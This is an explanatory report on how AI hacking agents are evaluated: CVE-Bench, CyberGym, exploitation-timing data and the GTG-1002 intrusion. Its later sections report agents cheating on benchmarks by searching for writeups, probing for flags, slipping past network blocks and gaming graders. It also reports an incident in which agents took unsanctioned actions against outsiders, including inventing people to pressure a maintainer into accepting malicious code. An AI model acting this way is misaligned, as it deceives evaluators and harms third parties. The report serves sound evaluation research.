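CyberGym varies the information given to the agent in finer steps. Wang and colleagues collected 1,507 past memory-safety flaws in 188 projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for automatically finding bugs in open-source software. The agent must produce an input that crashes the program as it was before the repair but not the repaired version. Such a crash proves that the flaw exists and that the agent can trigger it, but it is a weaker achievement than an exploit in CVE-Bench, which must give the attacker something useful, such as access to a database.

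| Level | What the agent receives | Work that the new information removes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The program's code from before the repair | None |
| 1 | The code and a description of the flaw | Deciding what kind of flaw to look for, and roughly where |
| 2 | All of this, plus the chain of function calls that led to a known crash | Pinning down the exact place in the code |
| 3 | All of this, plus the repair and the repaired code | Working out what the developers' mistake was |

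At every level, the agent still has to construct the input that triggers the flaw. The description given at level 1 is short, with a median of 24 words, but the median project has 387,491 lines of code, so a phrase that names one function greatly narrows the search.

With only the code, an agent running GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the flaws. With the description as well, it reproduced 141 of 1,507, or 9.4%, almost three times as many. For this model, knowing roughly where the flaw was did not remove most of the difficulty. Wang and colleagues report that the extra information at levels 2 and 3 raised success much further. The difficulty seems to be linked to the length of the input needed to trigger the flaw. When the known triggering input was longer than 100 bytes, as it was for about two thirds of the flaws, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded only around 10% of the time.

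The comparison between levels 0 and 1 has two weaknesses. The score counts only the intended flaw, so an agent at level 0 that finds a different one gets no credit, and the 3.5% understates how often agents find flaws. Some of the flaws may also have been in the model's training data. For the 142 flaws that became public after GPT-4.1's training data ended, the agent reproduced five without the description and eight with it. This is a much smaller improvement, although counts this small could easily have differed by chance.

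Wang and colleagues consider level 3 the realistic one-day setting because attackers routinely study a vendor's patch to learn what it fixed, then attack machines that don't have it yet. CVE-Bench uses "one-day" for a setting in which the agent gets only a description. Two "one-day" scores may therefore come from agents that had very different amounts of help.

*BountyBench* (2025) consists of 40 paid bug reports on 25 systems, with separate tasks for detecting, exploiting and repairing each flaw. The reports that experts submit for such payments contain the location of the flaw and steps for reproducing it, far more than a CVE description offers. An organisation that receives a report has to follow these steps to check that the flaw is real, and the exploit task represents this work. It can be hard because the reports are often incomplete or ambiguous. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) asks agents to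 complete the whole sequence of finding a flaw, triggering it and repairing it.

### How much the description adds for newer models

All the models above date from 2025 or earlier. Fan and colleagues tested four newer openly available models on the corrected CVE-Bench, in both settings. They turned internet access off so the agents couldn't look up exploits online. The table shows the share of the 40 tasks that each model solved, on average in one attempt and at least once in 16 attempts.

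| Model | One attempt, no description | One attempt, description | 16 attempts, no description | 16 attempts, description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.3% | 26.1% | 20.0% | 37.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 13.4% | 15.8% | 17.5% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 13.0% | 16.9% | 15.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 14.7% | 16.8% | 15.0% | 27.5% |

In a single attempt, the description added between 2 and 8 percentage points. Over 16 attempts, it nearly doubled the number of tasks solved. Without the description, repeated attempts helped little. Kimi K2.5 solved 18.3% of the tasks in an average attempt and 20% in at least one of the 16, so it must have broken into the same few applications nearly every time. With the description, further attempts kept producing new successes.

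Fan and colleagues also tested a method in which the model reads the record of each failed attempt, diagnoses what went wrong and rewrites the agent's instructions and reference notes for the next one, within the same limit of 16 attempts. With these revisions but no description, Kimi K2.5 solved 37.5% of the tasks, the same share it had solved with the description but no revisions. With both, it solved 45%. Qwen3 with revisions solved 32.5% with or without the description, so the difference between the two settings disappeared. For these models, learning from failed attempts was therefore a fairly good substitute for the published description. Another table in the paper lists one task fewer for several of the revised agents.

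Even without internet access, the agents could use ready-made attacks from Metasploit, which was installed on the test machine. The flaws were also public before the models' release, so a description could have prompted a model to reproduce something from its training data. Fan and colleagues checked the successful runs for signs of this. The agents had generally examined the target, built an attack and adjusted it to the target's responses, so the researchers concluded that memorised answers were unlikely to be the main explanation.

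A zero-day setting also depends on limiting what the agent can search for. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *PenForge*, reached 30% on CVE-Bench without the descriptions, against 10% for the best agents in the original paper. Their program surveys the application, then uses a commercial search service to retrieve background knowledge about weaknesses and attack methods. An agent that identified the application could use such a service to look up its published flaws, which would put the agent in the one-day setting. Huang and colleagues don't say whether this happened. They also used a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the original agents used GPT-4o, so not all of the improvement comes from their method.

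The published scores of the leading commercial models are much higher. Fan and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, scored 90% in the zero-day setting on 34 of the 40 tasks, without seeing the source code. They list no corresponding score with the description, but it could be at most 10 points higher, a much smaller gap than the one that made GPT-4's results famous.

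The 90% score needs some caution because OpenAI ran the first version of the benchmark, which had faulty checks. Fan and colleagues don't treat the score as comparable with their own. The vulnerabilities had also been public for well over a year, so a model that recognised the application might have recalled the CVE entry even in the "zero-day" test, where the testers withheld the description. Even so, the open models scored only 15% to 20%, and it would take a great deal of error and recall to explain all of the difference.

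Testing agents on unpublished flaws avoids the problem of recall, and there is evidence that agents can find some of these flaws. In 2025, Wang and colleagues ran agents on the latest versions of 431 open-source projects and asked them to find any flaw. GPT-4.1 found 7 previously unknown flaws and GPT-5 found 22, with four found by both. Forescout, a security company, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 can find and exploit flaws without elaborate prompts. Its researchers used AI tools to discover four unknown flaws in OpenNDS, a program that manages access to public wireless networks, including one that their earlier manual analysis had missed.

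Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* describes an experiment in building exploits for a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a program that runs JavaScript. No public exploit existed for the agents to retrieve. Two agents studied the source code and used trial and error to turn the flaw into the ability to read and change the target program's memory. They solved most of Heelan's challenges in under an hour each.

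By contrast, *ZeroDayBench* found that GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 could not yet find and repair 22 new critical flaws on their own, though a model that found a flaw but failed to repair it would also fail the test. GPT-5 found the 22 flaws described above by searching 431 projects, which is very different from finding a way into one chosen system. An attacker who would accept any vulnerable program may no longer need a published description, but a description still helps a lot in breaking into a particular company, unless the agent can find a flaw in whatever software the company uses.

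### What CAISI's rule leaves for the agent to do

CAISI's revised instructions for CVE-Bench are meant to isolate the step of building an exploit. The agent has the description and may read the target's source code, but it may not look up anything more about the flaw. An agent that follows this rule has to locate the flaw in the code, work out how to trigger it and write its own exploit that works on a running server. In Fang and colleagues' study, opening one of the exploits linked from a CVE entry would have broken the rule.

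CAISI also now requires the agent to cause the outcome by exploiting the described CVE. An agent that floods a server with junk instead, as CAISI saw models do in earlier runs, fails the task.

AutoGPT really did break into the payroll system, but it would fail under CAISI's rule because it used a flaw other than the listed CVE. That result suits an evaluator who wants to know whether an agent can turn a given description into an exploit, but not one who wants to know whether the agent could get into the payroll system, since an attacker would use either flaw. Enforcing the rule also requires checking which flaw an agent used. Huang and colleagues' program logged in to the same payroll system as administrator, which they counted as a success against the listed CVE, but Zhu and colleagues' account suggests that it may have used the separate weakness in the login form.

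Permission to read source code can also expose the repair, because the code of a newer version usually contains it. An agent that downloads and compares both versions learns what the developers changed, which is the kind of help that CyberGym gives only at level 3. CAISI's rule is unclear on whether this counts as inspecting the source code or as looking up additional information about the vulnerability. An evaluator who wants to exclude the repair could supply the vulnerable version and block downloads of later ones.

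Real attackers don't have to follow CAISI's rule. When a flaw's public entry links to a working exploit, as Rohlf found for 11 of Fang and colleagues' 15 flaws, a score earned under the rule probably understates what an attacker with the same agent could do to an unpatched server. When the public record contains little more than a description, the rule forbids almost nothing that would have helped, so the score should be close to what the attacker could achieve.

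## Whether real attackers can find the same answers

Nobody in the debate denies that attackers can search the web. But the realism view justifies counting a copied solution only if a search would also find a solution for the system the attacker wants to break into, which is true of only some targets.

### Which answers work outside the test

A copied flag is useless outside its contest, and the method in a writeup works only on systems with the same weakness. Contest organisers plant that weakness, so players know there is something to find. An attacker who learns from a writeup how to extract secrets from an exposed .git directory can try it on thousands of websites and will probably find a few whose owners made that mistake, but any one particular company probably hasn't made it. Writeups therefore help criminals who will take any victim much more than they help someone with a chosen target.

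A public exploit transfers best to real attacks, because many organisations run the same software. It works, perhaps with small changes, on every unpatched copy of the affected version, and many copies stay unpatched. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) tracks how organisations fix the flaws on the list of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, a different body from CAISI). Organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), Verizon blames the sharp increase in the number of flaws, which made it harder to decide what to patch first.

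An agent can pass a software repair test by copying the developer's fix, but an attacker who studies that fix still has to build an exploit. Passing the test this way is no evidence that the agent could build one.

More groups of attackers can start exploiting a flaw after it is patched. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on the incident-response firm's investigations during 2025 and on tracking by its parent company, Google. At least four groups probably exploited a flaw in SAP NetWeaver, a platform for business software, before SAP issued a patch in April 2025, and Google tracked six more that exploited it afterwards. For a flaw in Microsoft SharePoint, the counts were at least two groups before the July patches and three more after them. These counts are consistent with disclosure leading more groups to attack, but Mandiant doesn't say whether the later groups studied the patch, downloaded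 an exploit or got one from another group.

When a test uses an old flaw to stand in for a zero-day, an agent with web access may find a published answer, which a real zero-day would not have. Agents can also add to the available material during a test. In AISI's July 2026 incident, one agent left public messages on GitHub for other agents working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used them. The first attacker to approach a real network would have no such notes.

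### How many attacks use flaws that are already public

Exploits are the most common way into a victim's network, but they account for only about a third of break-ins. Verizon found that 31% of breaches began with the exploitation of a flaw and 13% with stolen credentials. Mandiant puts exploits at 32% of the investigations in which it could identify the way in. For attacks on cloud systems, its figure is only 6%, and voice phishing was the most common way in. Of the incidents in Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026), 43.9% involved valid accounts without multi-factor authentication. Each firm sees a different set of victims, which probably explains most of the disagreement about credentials. By Verizon's and Mandiant's counts, attackers could have used looked-up exploits in at most a third of initial entries, although they may also use public exploits once they are inside.

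VulnCheck, a company that sells information about exploits, maintains its own list of flaws that attackers have used. It counts each flaw once, when evidence of exploitation first appears. The table shows how long after the CVE's publication that evidence appeared, based on the counts in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026).

| Time from CVE publication to first known exploitation | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
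|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 29.0% | 23.4% |
| 1 to 31 days | 9.0% | 15.2% |
| 32 days to a year | 25.8% | 31.5% |
| 1 to 2 years | 10.4% | 11.3% |
| 2 to 4 years | 13.2% | 7.5% |
| More than 4 years | 12.6% | 11.1% |

About 71% of the flaws on the list for 2025, and 77% for early 2026, were public before anyone saw attackers using them. The share that attackers were using by publication day has no clear trend. It was 23.6% in 2024 (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 2026*), rose in 2025, and fell back to almost the 2024 level in early 2026.

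These percentages have errors in both directions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) quotes Garrity, a VulnCheck researcher, saying that vendors had described some of the flaws in public advisories before the CVE appeared. Attackers may have been reading those advisories, so not every flaw in the top row was a zero-day. Investigators can also take months to notice an attack, so some flaws in the lower rows may have begun as zero-days.

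A list of flaws also gives a flaw that attackers used once the same weight as one they used against hundreds of companies. Weighting by damage makes zero-days look more important. The three flaws that Mandiant saw most often in its 2025 investigations, in SAP NetWeaver, SharePoint and Oracle's E-Business Suite, all probably began as zero-days. VulnCheck (2026) reports that 56.4% of the 2025 flaws used in ransomware attacks were discovered because attackers were already exploiting them. The realism view is therefore better supported for the many flaws that attackers pick up after disclosure than for those behind some of the worst campaigns.

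### How fast exploitation follows disclosure

Published figures for the delay between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation range from minus seven days to 80. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports a median of 80 days between a CVE's publication and known exploitation, down from 120 in 2025. Rapid7 reports a median of 5.0 days between publication and addition to CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 8.5. Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026) cites Mandiant's estimate that attackers first exploit the average flaw seven days before disclosure or a patch.

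The three figures measure different things. Garrity's median includes flaws that were years old when attackers first used them, while Rapid7's seems to cover only severe, newly disclosed ones. An average can fall below zero if attackers use some flaws long before disclosure, even when they first use most flaws afterwards.

The fall in the median from 120 days to 80 doesn't show that attackers have become faster. In both periods, the first known attack on 38% to 39% of the flaws came before publication or within 31 days after it. The share that were more than a year old fell from 36% to 30%, and the share in between grew. There were also 45% more new CVEs than in the previous six months, so attackers had more recent flaws to choose from, which alone would lower the median.

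CISA (2026) nevertheless tightened its deadlines in June with a directive that requires federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer the rest. Garrity lists its four criteria as evidence of exploitation, ease of automation, high technical impact and public exposure. CyberScoop reports that agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four, and that concern about AI was part of the motive. An organisation that takes 43 days to fix a flaw, the median Verizon reports, gives attackers that long to find and use whatever is public.

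### How many flaws have public exploit code

Even when a flaw is public, a search may not return a working exploit. VulnCheck counted more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 of the CVEs from 2025, and says that much of the growth came from AI-generated code, some of which is misleading or doesn't work. It also says that attackers exploited about 1% of flaws, and that 47.7% of the 884 newly exploited flaws, or about 422, had 2025 CVE numbers. If those 422 are the 1%, there were about 42,000 CVEs for the year, and about a quarter of them had some exploit code. Because VulnCheck rounds the 1%, the share with exploit code could be anywhere from an eighth to over a third.

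Comparing the counts without the 1% avoids this problem. There were about 25 flaws from 2025 with published exploit code for every one that attackers are known to have used. So a published exploit is weak evidence that anybody would attack with it, partly because some of the code doesn't work. The lack of one is also weak evidence that nobody would attack, since about a third of the year's ransomware flaws still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. An attacker without a private exploit would have had to write one for those flaws, and so would an agent, however well it searched.

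### Intrusions in which attackers used AI

The best-documented intrusion by an AI agent relied on public tools. Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign in November 2025 and calls the attacker GTG-1002. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how the attacker ran Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on Kali Linux, an operating system that security testers use. The attacker connected open-source penetration-testing tools so that the agent could run them itself. The agent examined its surroundings, chose what to do and what data to collect, and carried out the commands. Its work covered reconnaissance, exploitation, movement inside the network and data theft. The campaign broke into government and critical-infrastructure targets in several countries.

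Guru and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, say the AI's contribution was to join these stages into one operation. They compared the methods of the attacker, GTG-1002, with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors, but got the highest possible score on Anthropic's own risk scale. Their account describes what the agent did but includes no comparison with a human team using the same tools, so we can't tell from it how much the agent helped the attackers.

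GTG-1002 was unusual among the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues analysed, which date from March 2025 to March 2026. Most account holders wanted help before the attack, and 67% used the model to develop malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one machine to others inside a victim's network. Anthropic chose these accounts because it had enough detail to classify them, so they don't represent everyone who misuses AI, or even everyone it banned. The blogger jcmunera (2026) reports that Verizon and Anthropic analysed a slightly smaller version of this data, covering 793 actors, and that fewer than 1% were rated high or critical risk.

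Verizon's findings on malware are similar. Most of the AI-assisted tools in its data did the same job as many existing programs, with a median of 55 known examples. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved techniques with one known example or none. Devdiscourse's *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* quotes Verizon's description of AI's main effect so far as "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect". The article's headline is wrong, because Verizon's 31% figure covers all breaches that began with a software flaw, whether or not anybody used AI.

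In a case Mandiant investigated, attackers tampered with a package that programmers install so that it delivered QUIETVAULT, a program that steals login credentials. QUIETVAULT checked whether the victim's computer had AI command-line tools and, if so, gave them a ready-made prompt to look for configuration files. A short script could probably have done the same search. Mandiant saw attackers use AI at several stages of their attacks in 2025 but doesn't consider 2025 a year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI".

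### What an agent adds when the exploit is public

GTG-1002 used open-source tools that anyone could have obtained without an agent, which makes it a hard case for the uplift view. But somebody still has to pick the right tool, make it work and repeat the process on other machines, and an agent may do any of this faster or for people who couldn't do it at all.

Agents should be useful for choosing exploits, since many published ones are broken or irrelevant. An agent can read a server's version number, try the candidate exploits on a copy of the software and discard those that fail. There is little evidence that attackers use agents this way. theCUBE Research reports that phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for initial access in Verizon's data, so much of the AI help attackers sought for initial access did not involve exploits.

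Adapting an exploit to a live target is also rare in the records, though less rare than it was. Guru and colleagues found few people using models to make decisions inside a victim's network. But between the first and second halves of their study year, occurrences of account discovery, which usually means the attacker is already inside, rose by 8.9%, while those of capability development fell by 12%. The proportion of actors at medium risk or above rose from 33% to 56%. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may account for part of this.

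Claims about speed go further than the published measurements. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), a press release, says attackers are using AI to cut the time needed to exploit known flaws from months to hours, but gives no figures for AI's contribution. Help Net Security notes that Verizon's incidents predate the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research, and explains the rise in exploitation mainly by slow patching. VulnCheck's unchanged first-month share is also hard to reconcile with a general acceleration on that scale, at least up to June 2026. An agent may well save one attacker weeks of work without changing when the flaw is first exploited.

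The scale of attacks is harder to judge from lists of exploited flaws. The number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while the number of new CVEs rose by 45%, so AI hasn't yet made exploitation grow as fast as disclosure. But an attacker who uses a hundred agents to run one public exploit adds victims without adding a flaw to the list. The spread of GTG-1002's victims is some evidence that agents help attackers reach more targets, though nobody has published the number of victims that the same people could have reached by hand.

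Some evidence suggests that AI reduces the need for skill. The median actor in Anthropic's data used the model for 16 different techniques, which Guru and colleagues say might have indicated a well-resourced operation five years ago. However, asking a model about a technique doesn't show that the actor carried it out. They also report low- and mid-skill actors using models in live operations. An actor's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (r = 0.28). That score reflects the threat the actor poses, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact, so the weak correlation doesn't show that unskilled people succeed as often as skilled ones.

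None of this measures H, the success rate without an agent. Anthropic sees what its customers ask but only sometimes what happens to their victims. Incident responders see the victim's network but often can't tell what software the attacker was running. The uplift view is right that the agent didn't contribute the public exploit, but judging by GTG-1002, the labour of running public tools may be the largest part of what an agent adds.

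### Which threats an open run describes

An open run is most informative about attackers who look for any unpatched copy of widely used software. Content management systems, the programs behind many websites, accounted for a third of the flaws that VulnCheck added in the first half of 2026, mostly because of WordPress plugins. If an agent uses a downloaded public exploit for such a plugin to break into a test site, an attacker could do the same to real sites that run the vulnerable version. The pass is good evidence of that danger but poor evidence that the agent can write exploits. To claim that the model increases the danger, an evaluator would also need to know how many attackers could have run the exploit without the model.

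The date of the test matters even for these flaws. In the first week after disclosure, an attacker may have a description and a patch but no working exploit. An agent tested on the same flaw two years later can find everything published since. A successful open run therefore shows that the agent can attack a server left unpatched for two years, but it overstates what the agent could have done in the first week, when many careful organisations are still testing the patch. This early period matters to defenders because attackers first used 15% of the flaws on VulnCheck's list for early 2026 between 1 and 31 days after publication.

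When attackers choose a specific target, the relevance of an open run depends on the software that target uses. A pass that depended on a public exploit is relevant to a company with an old, unpatched SharePoint server, but it exaggerates the risk to a company whose exposed systems are up to date or custom-built. An open run may still be informative about such a company if the agent used the web only for manuals and general tools.

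An agent's success with a looked-up solution is most misleading as evidence about zero-days. Public records of flaws found with AI's help don't provide the missing evidence. Garrity counted 1,061 such flaws and found that attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings from Project Glasswing, in which it uses its most capable model to look for flaws. Only 126 have become CVEs, and attackers have exploited one. Garrity concludes that the evidence so far doesn't support the alarm about AI-assisted discovery. His numbers are reasonable evidence against the claim that publishing AI-found flaws leads to a wave of attacks. They are much weaker evidence about flaws that attackers find themselves, because a criminal who finds a flaw with an agent has no reason to report it, and it would reach Garrity's list only after somebody caught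 the attack.

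## Testing with search on, off and compared

How much a looked-up answer should count depends on the target, but testers first have to find out whether the agent looked one up and whether it needed to. No single method shows both, so most testers combine several.

### Rules in the prompt

The simplest method is to tell the agent not to copy. Adams and colleagues at Poolside added a sentence to the SWE-Bench Pro prompts telling the agent not to use online solutions, hints specific to the task, or code from elsewhere in the project's history. They tested it on a version of their model that was especially prone to copying, and the agent copied less often but did not stop. They also argue that an explicit rule makes it fair to penalise an agent that still copies, because vague instructions can no longer be blamed.

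Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) tested such rules on a larger scale in *Every Model Cheats*. They ran 22 models with web search on the 23 medium-difficulty challenges in Cybench, once under each of three prompts. One prompt had no rule about cheating, one had a plain rule to exploit the actual vulnerability and not search for the flag or the solution, and one had a strict rule that listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. Agents attempted to cheat in 33.0% of runs with no rule, 18.6% with the plain rule and 8.5% with the strict one. These attempts include probing the test machine for the flag as well as searching for writeups, and probing made up a larger share of them as the rules tightened.

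The table shows how many of the 23 challenges some of the models passed. A pass is "flagged" if the agent also attempted to cheat. The last row leaves out Grok 4.20, whose run under the plain rule broke down.

| Model | No rule | Plain rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 clean, 11 flagged | 20 clean, 0 flagged | 14 clean, 0 flagged |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 clean, 8 flagged | 9 clean, 2 flagged | 7 clean, 1 flagged |
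| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 clean, 6 flagged | 10 clean, 1 flagged | 10 clean, 0 flagged |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7 clean, 2 flagged | 3 clean, 3 flagged | 9 clean, 0 flagged |
| 21 models together | 130 clean, 75 flagged | 174 clean, 30 flagged | 173 clean, 8 flagged |

The 21 models passed 205 challenges with no rule and 204 with the plain rule, so the rule hardly changed how many flags they recovered and mostly changed how they got them. Kouremetis and colleagues go too far in attributing the whole gap between the pass rate without a rule (41.5%) and the clean rate (26.1%) to cheating, because their audit flags a pass if the agent searched for a writeup at any point, even if it then solved the challenge itself. The results under the plain rule suggest that many of these agents could have passed without the writeup. However, the challenges date from 2022 to 2024, so some agents may have remembered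 solutions instead, which the audit didn't check.

Rules can also increase cheating. Gemini 3 Flash attempted to cheat in 30% of its runs with no rule and in 70% with the plain rule. In *CheatBench*, Gemini 3.8 Flash also cheated more after a reminder to solve the problem itself. A threat may also discourage an agent from legitimate work. Opus 4.8 solved 20 challenges under the plain rule but only 14 under the strict one, although with one run per challenge, some of that difference could be luck.

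CAISI's rewritten prompts put the rules in labelled blocks, separate from hints. The old CVE-Bench prompt contained a threat that a model that looked up details would "fail the interview". After the change, CAISI got fewer false alarms from its transcript reviewers, presumably because they had an exact rule to apply. CAISI gives no figure for how much cheating fell.

*CheatBench* objects to explicit bans because they signal to the agent that someone may be checking. A test with a ban may therefore underestimate how often agents cheat in ordinary use. This is a serious problem for a study of conduct, but any reduction in cheating helps a tester who only wants a clean measure of skill.

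### Removing the answers

A stricter approach is to block access to the answers, as Cursor, CAIS and Scale AI did for SWE-Bench Pro. Cursor left package registries open, CAIS blocked only GitHub's addresses, and Scale AI let the agent's machine connect only to the model. CAIS warns that stronger models may find ways around its blocks. Dan and colleagues at Scale AI also turned off web tools that run outside the agent's machine, because closing its network doesn't stop searches that another computer runs for the agent.

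A list of blocked sites covers only the sources testers thought of, and Poolside's agents looked elsewhere once GitHub was blocked. A list of allowed sites is safer, but the allowed sites may also contain fixes. Package registries distribute newer versions of many of the projects that testers take bugs from, and CAISI found o3 installing a newer version of a library to read the repaired code. Cursor's sealed scores may therefore still include a few retrieved fixes. Jain describes the network restriction as a best-effort control.

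Closing the network can also break setup and grading, which Poolside found needed GitHub even when the agent didn't. To avoid this, Scale AI opens the network for setup, closes it while the agent works, and reopens it for grading, when 32 of the tasks download something. In one of its sealed runs, an agent disguised a forbidden request as permitted traffic, but the block still stopped it.

Agents also go online for legitimate reasons. CAISI found that its agents most often used internet access to install software packages, and that on hacking tasks they also read documentation. For this reason, it takes only its coding tests fully offline and keeps a list of approved sites for its cyber tests. It plans to keep monitoring which sites models try to reach and to adjust the policy.

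The approved list is a compromise. A reader who holds the realism view can fairly object that an attacker's agent could use an obscure tool from a site CAISI never thought to approve, so the score may be somewhat too low. Testing with the list is still much closer to a real attack than testing fully offline.

### Reading the transcripts

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a method in which three language models review each transcript. Each model receives the intended solution and the known kinds of cheating on that benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore. It rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reports a case if the average is at least 5. Including the intended solution helped a lot, because designers hide flags in many ways and reviewers without it often mistook a legitimate solution for a shortcut. CAISI deliberately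 made its early reviewers overzealous, since people can discard false alarms but would never see the cases that reviewers missed.

Kouremetis and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and read several hundred transcripts themselves to see where it failed. It often overlooked cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, and the average run had about 111. So they added a program that searches every transcript for suspicious patterns, such as a contest's name in a web query. The judge then reconsidered each case where it and the program disagreed, and a person resolved any remaining disagreements.

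If the judge and the program both found nothing, the researchers generally accepted the run as clean, so a kind of cheating that neither could recognise would go undetected. Adams and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in Poolside's judges, which catch only the forms of copying the team already knows. To address this, Poolside has people and models keep reading samples, and it logs the agent's network requests to show which sites it contacted. The judge, Sonnet 4.6, was also one of the 22 models under test, and it had the second-lowest rate of attempted cheating. The pattern search makes favouritism less likely, but a judge from outside the test would have been better.

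Two careful reviews of the same benchmark can report very different cheating rates. Hamin and Edelman report that cheating produced a successful solution in at least 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench logs. Of Kouremetis and colleagues' runs without a rule, 15.4% ended in a flagged pass. Their models were newer and had a dedicated search tool, which probably explains part of the difference. But CAISI counted only solutions that came from cheating, while the other team counted every pass that included an attempt to cheat. A percentage of "cheated" runs is hard to interpret unless the evaluator says which of these was counted.

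### Private and newly written tasks

Private tasks, which Cursor prefers, should satisfy both the validity and the realism views, at least for targets that nobody has written up. But privacy only keeps models from finding the answer, and they can still cheat in other ways. CAISI's version of CVE-Bench mixes public and private tasks, and models successfully cheated its scoring system in 4.8% of the logs, by far the highest rate in CAISI's review. If a private task uses a public CVE, an exploit may also be online.

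New tasks are expensive too. Scale AI paid 23 engineers for 404 hours just to judge suspected defects in an existing benchmark. Live contests provide new tasks for free, but each happens only once, so later models face different problems and their scores are hard to compare.

Outsiders also can't check a test that is kept private. CAISI suggests that evaluators publish transcripts for a representative part of the test and hold back the rest. It advises benchmark makers to consider sharing solution files only on request, because later agents could find solutions that were published to help reviewers.

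### The same tasks, sealed and open

Running the same agent on the same tasks with search on and off gives the scores S and O, but the gap between them combines the effect of published solutions with the effect of manuals and packages.

A run limited to an approved list of sites, like CAISI's, would help to separate these effects. In the earlier example, the agent solved 40% of the tasks sealed and 65% open. If it solved 45% with approved sites only, then packages and manuals would account for about 5 points of the gap, and the rest of the web, mostly published solutions, for the other 20. Nobody has published all three scores for one agent on one benchmark, although the extra run costs no more than the other two.

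Small gaps are hard to distinguish from chance. GLM-5.3's scores under two scaffolds differed by six tasks, or 0.9 points, and Dan and colleagues give that difference a 95% interval from 2.8 points in one direction to 0.9 in the other. Two runs that differ only in network access would vary about as much. So when Cursor found a gap of less than one point for Opus 4.6, the true gap could have been zero or two points. Most hacking benchmarks have far fewer tasks. On Cybench's 40 challenges, one task is worth 2.5 points, so testers need several runs of each task in each condition.

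Repeating sealed and open runs gets expensive. Runs in the prompt experiment used about 3.7 million tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that rate, testing one model with five sealed and five open runs on each of 40 challenges would use about 1.5 billion tokens.

Jain worries that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. This applies especially to sealed runs, because a missing history or lack of network access is a strong hint that the run is a test. The *CheatBench* experiments offer some reassurance, since agents that said they suspected a test of their honesty did not cheat any less than the others. But an agent may suspect a test without writing it down, and this comparison can't detect that.

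### The risk of an open network

Measuring O on the live internet exposes other people to the agent. In July 2026, AISI was comparing two simulated networks on which agents practise attacks. It ran seven models a total of 122 times, with internet access on and the developers' safety filters off. On 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and AISI stopped every run within an hour.

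In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that several attempts came close to succeeding and that only human vigilance stopped them.

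AISI points to several causes. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need such instructions. Since then, it has been building finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a run, and it is adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route.

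The harm came from agents that could send things out as well as read the web. Letting an agent read but not post, upload or create accounts would probably remove much of the danger and still allow it to find a writeup or a manual. It would not be a complete safeguard, since agents in other tests have tried to get around network restrictions.

### Counting the doubtful runs

Even if evaluators identify every improper run, they still have to decide how to score it. METR (2026), a research nonprofit that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. The same runs gave three very different time horizons, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

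| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The results range from about a day and a half of work to nearly seven weeks. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so the interval reaches more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three results a robust measurement.

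METR's definition of cheating includes exploiting bugs in the test environment and using any strategy that the task disallows, as well as looking up answers. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, which is a form of retrieval. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests, which is closer to grader gaming. The spread from 11.3 to over 270 hours therefore doesn't measure how much published answers helped the model.

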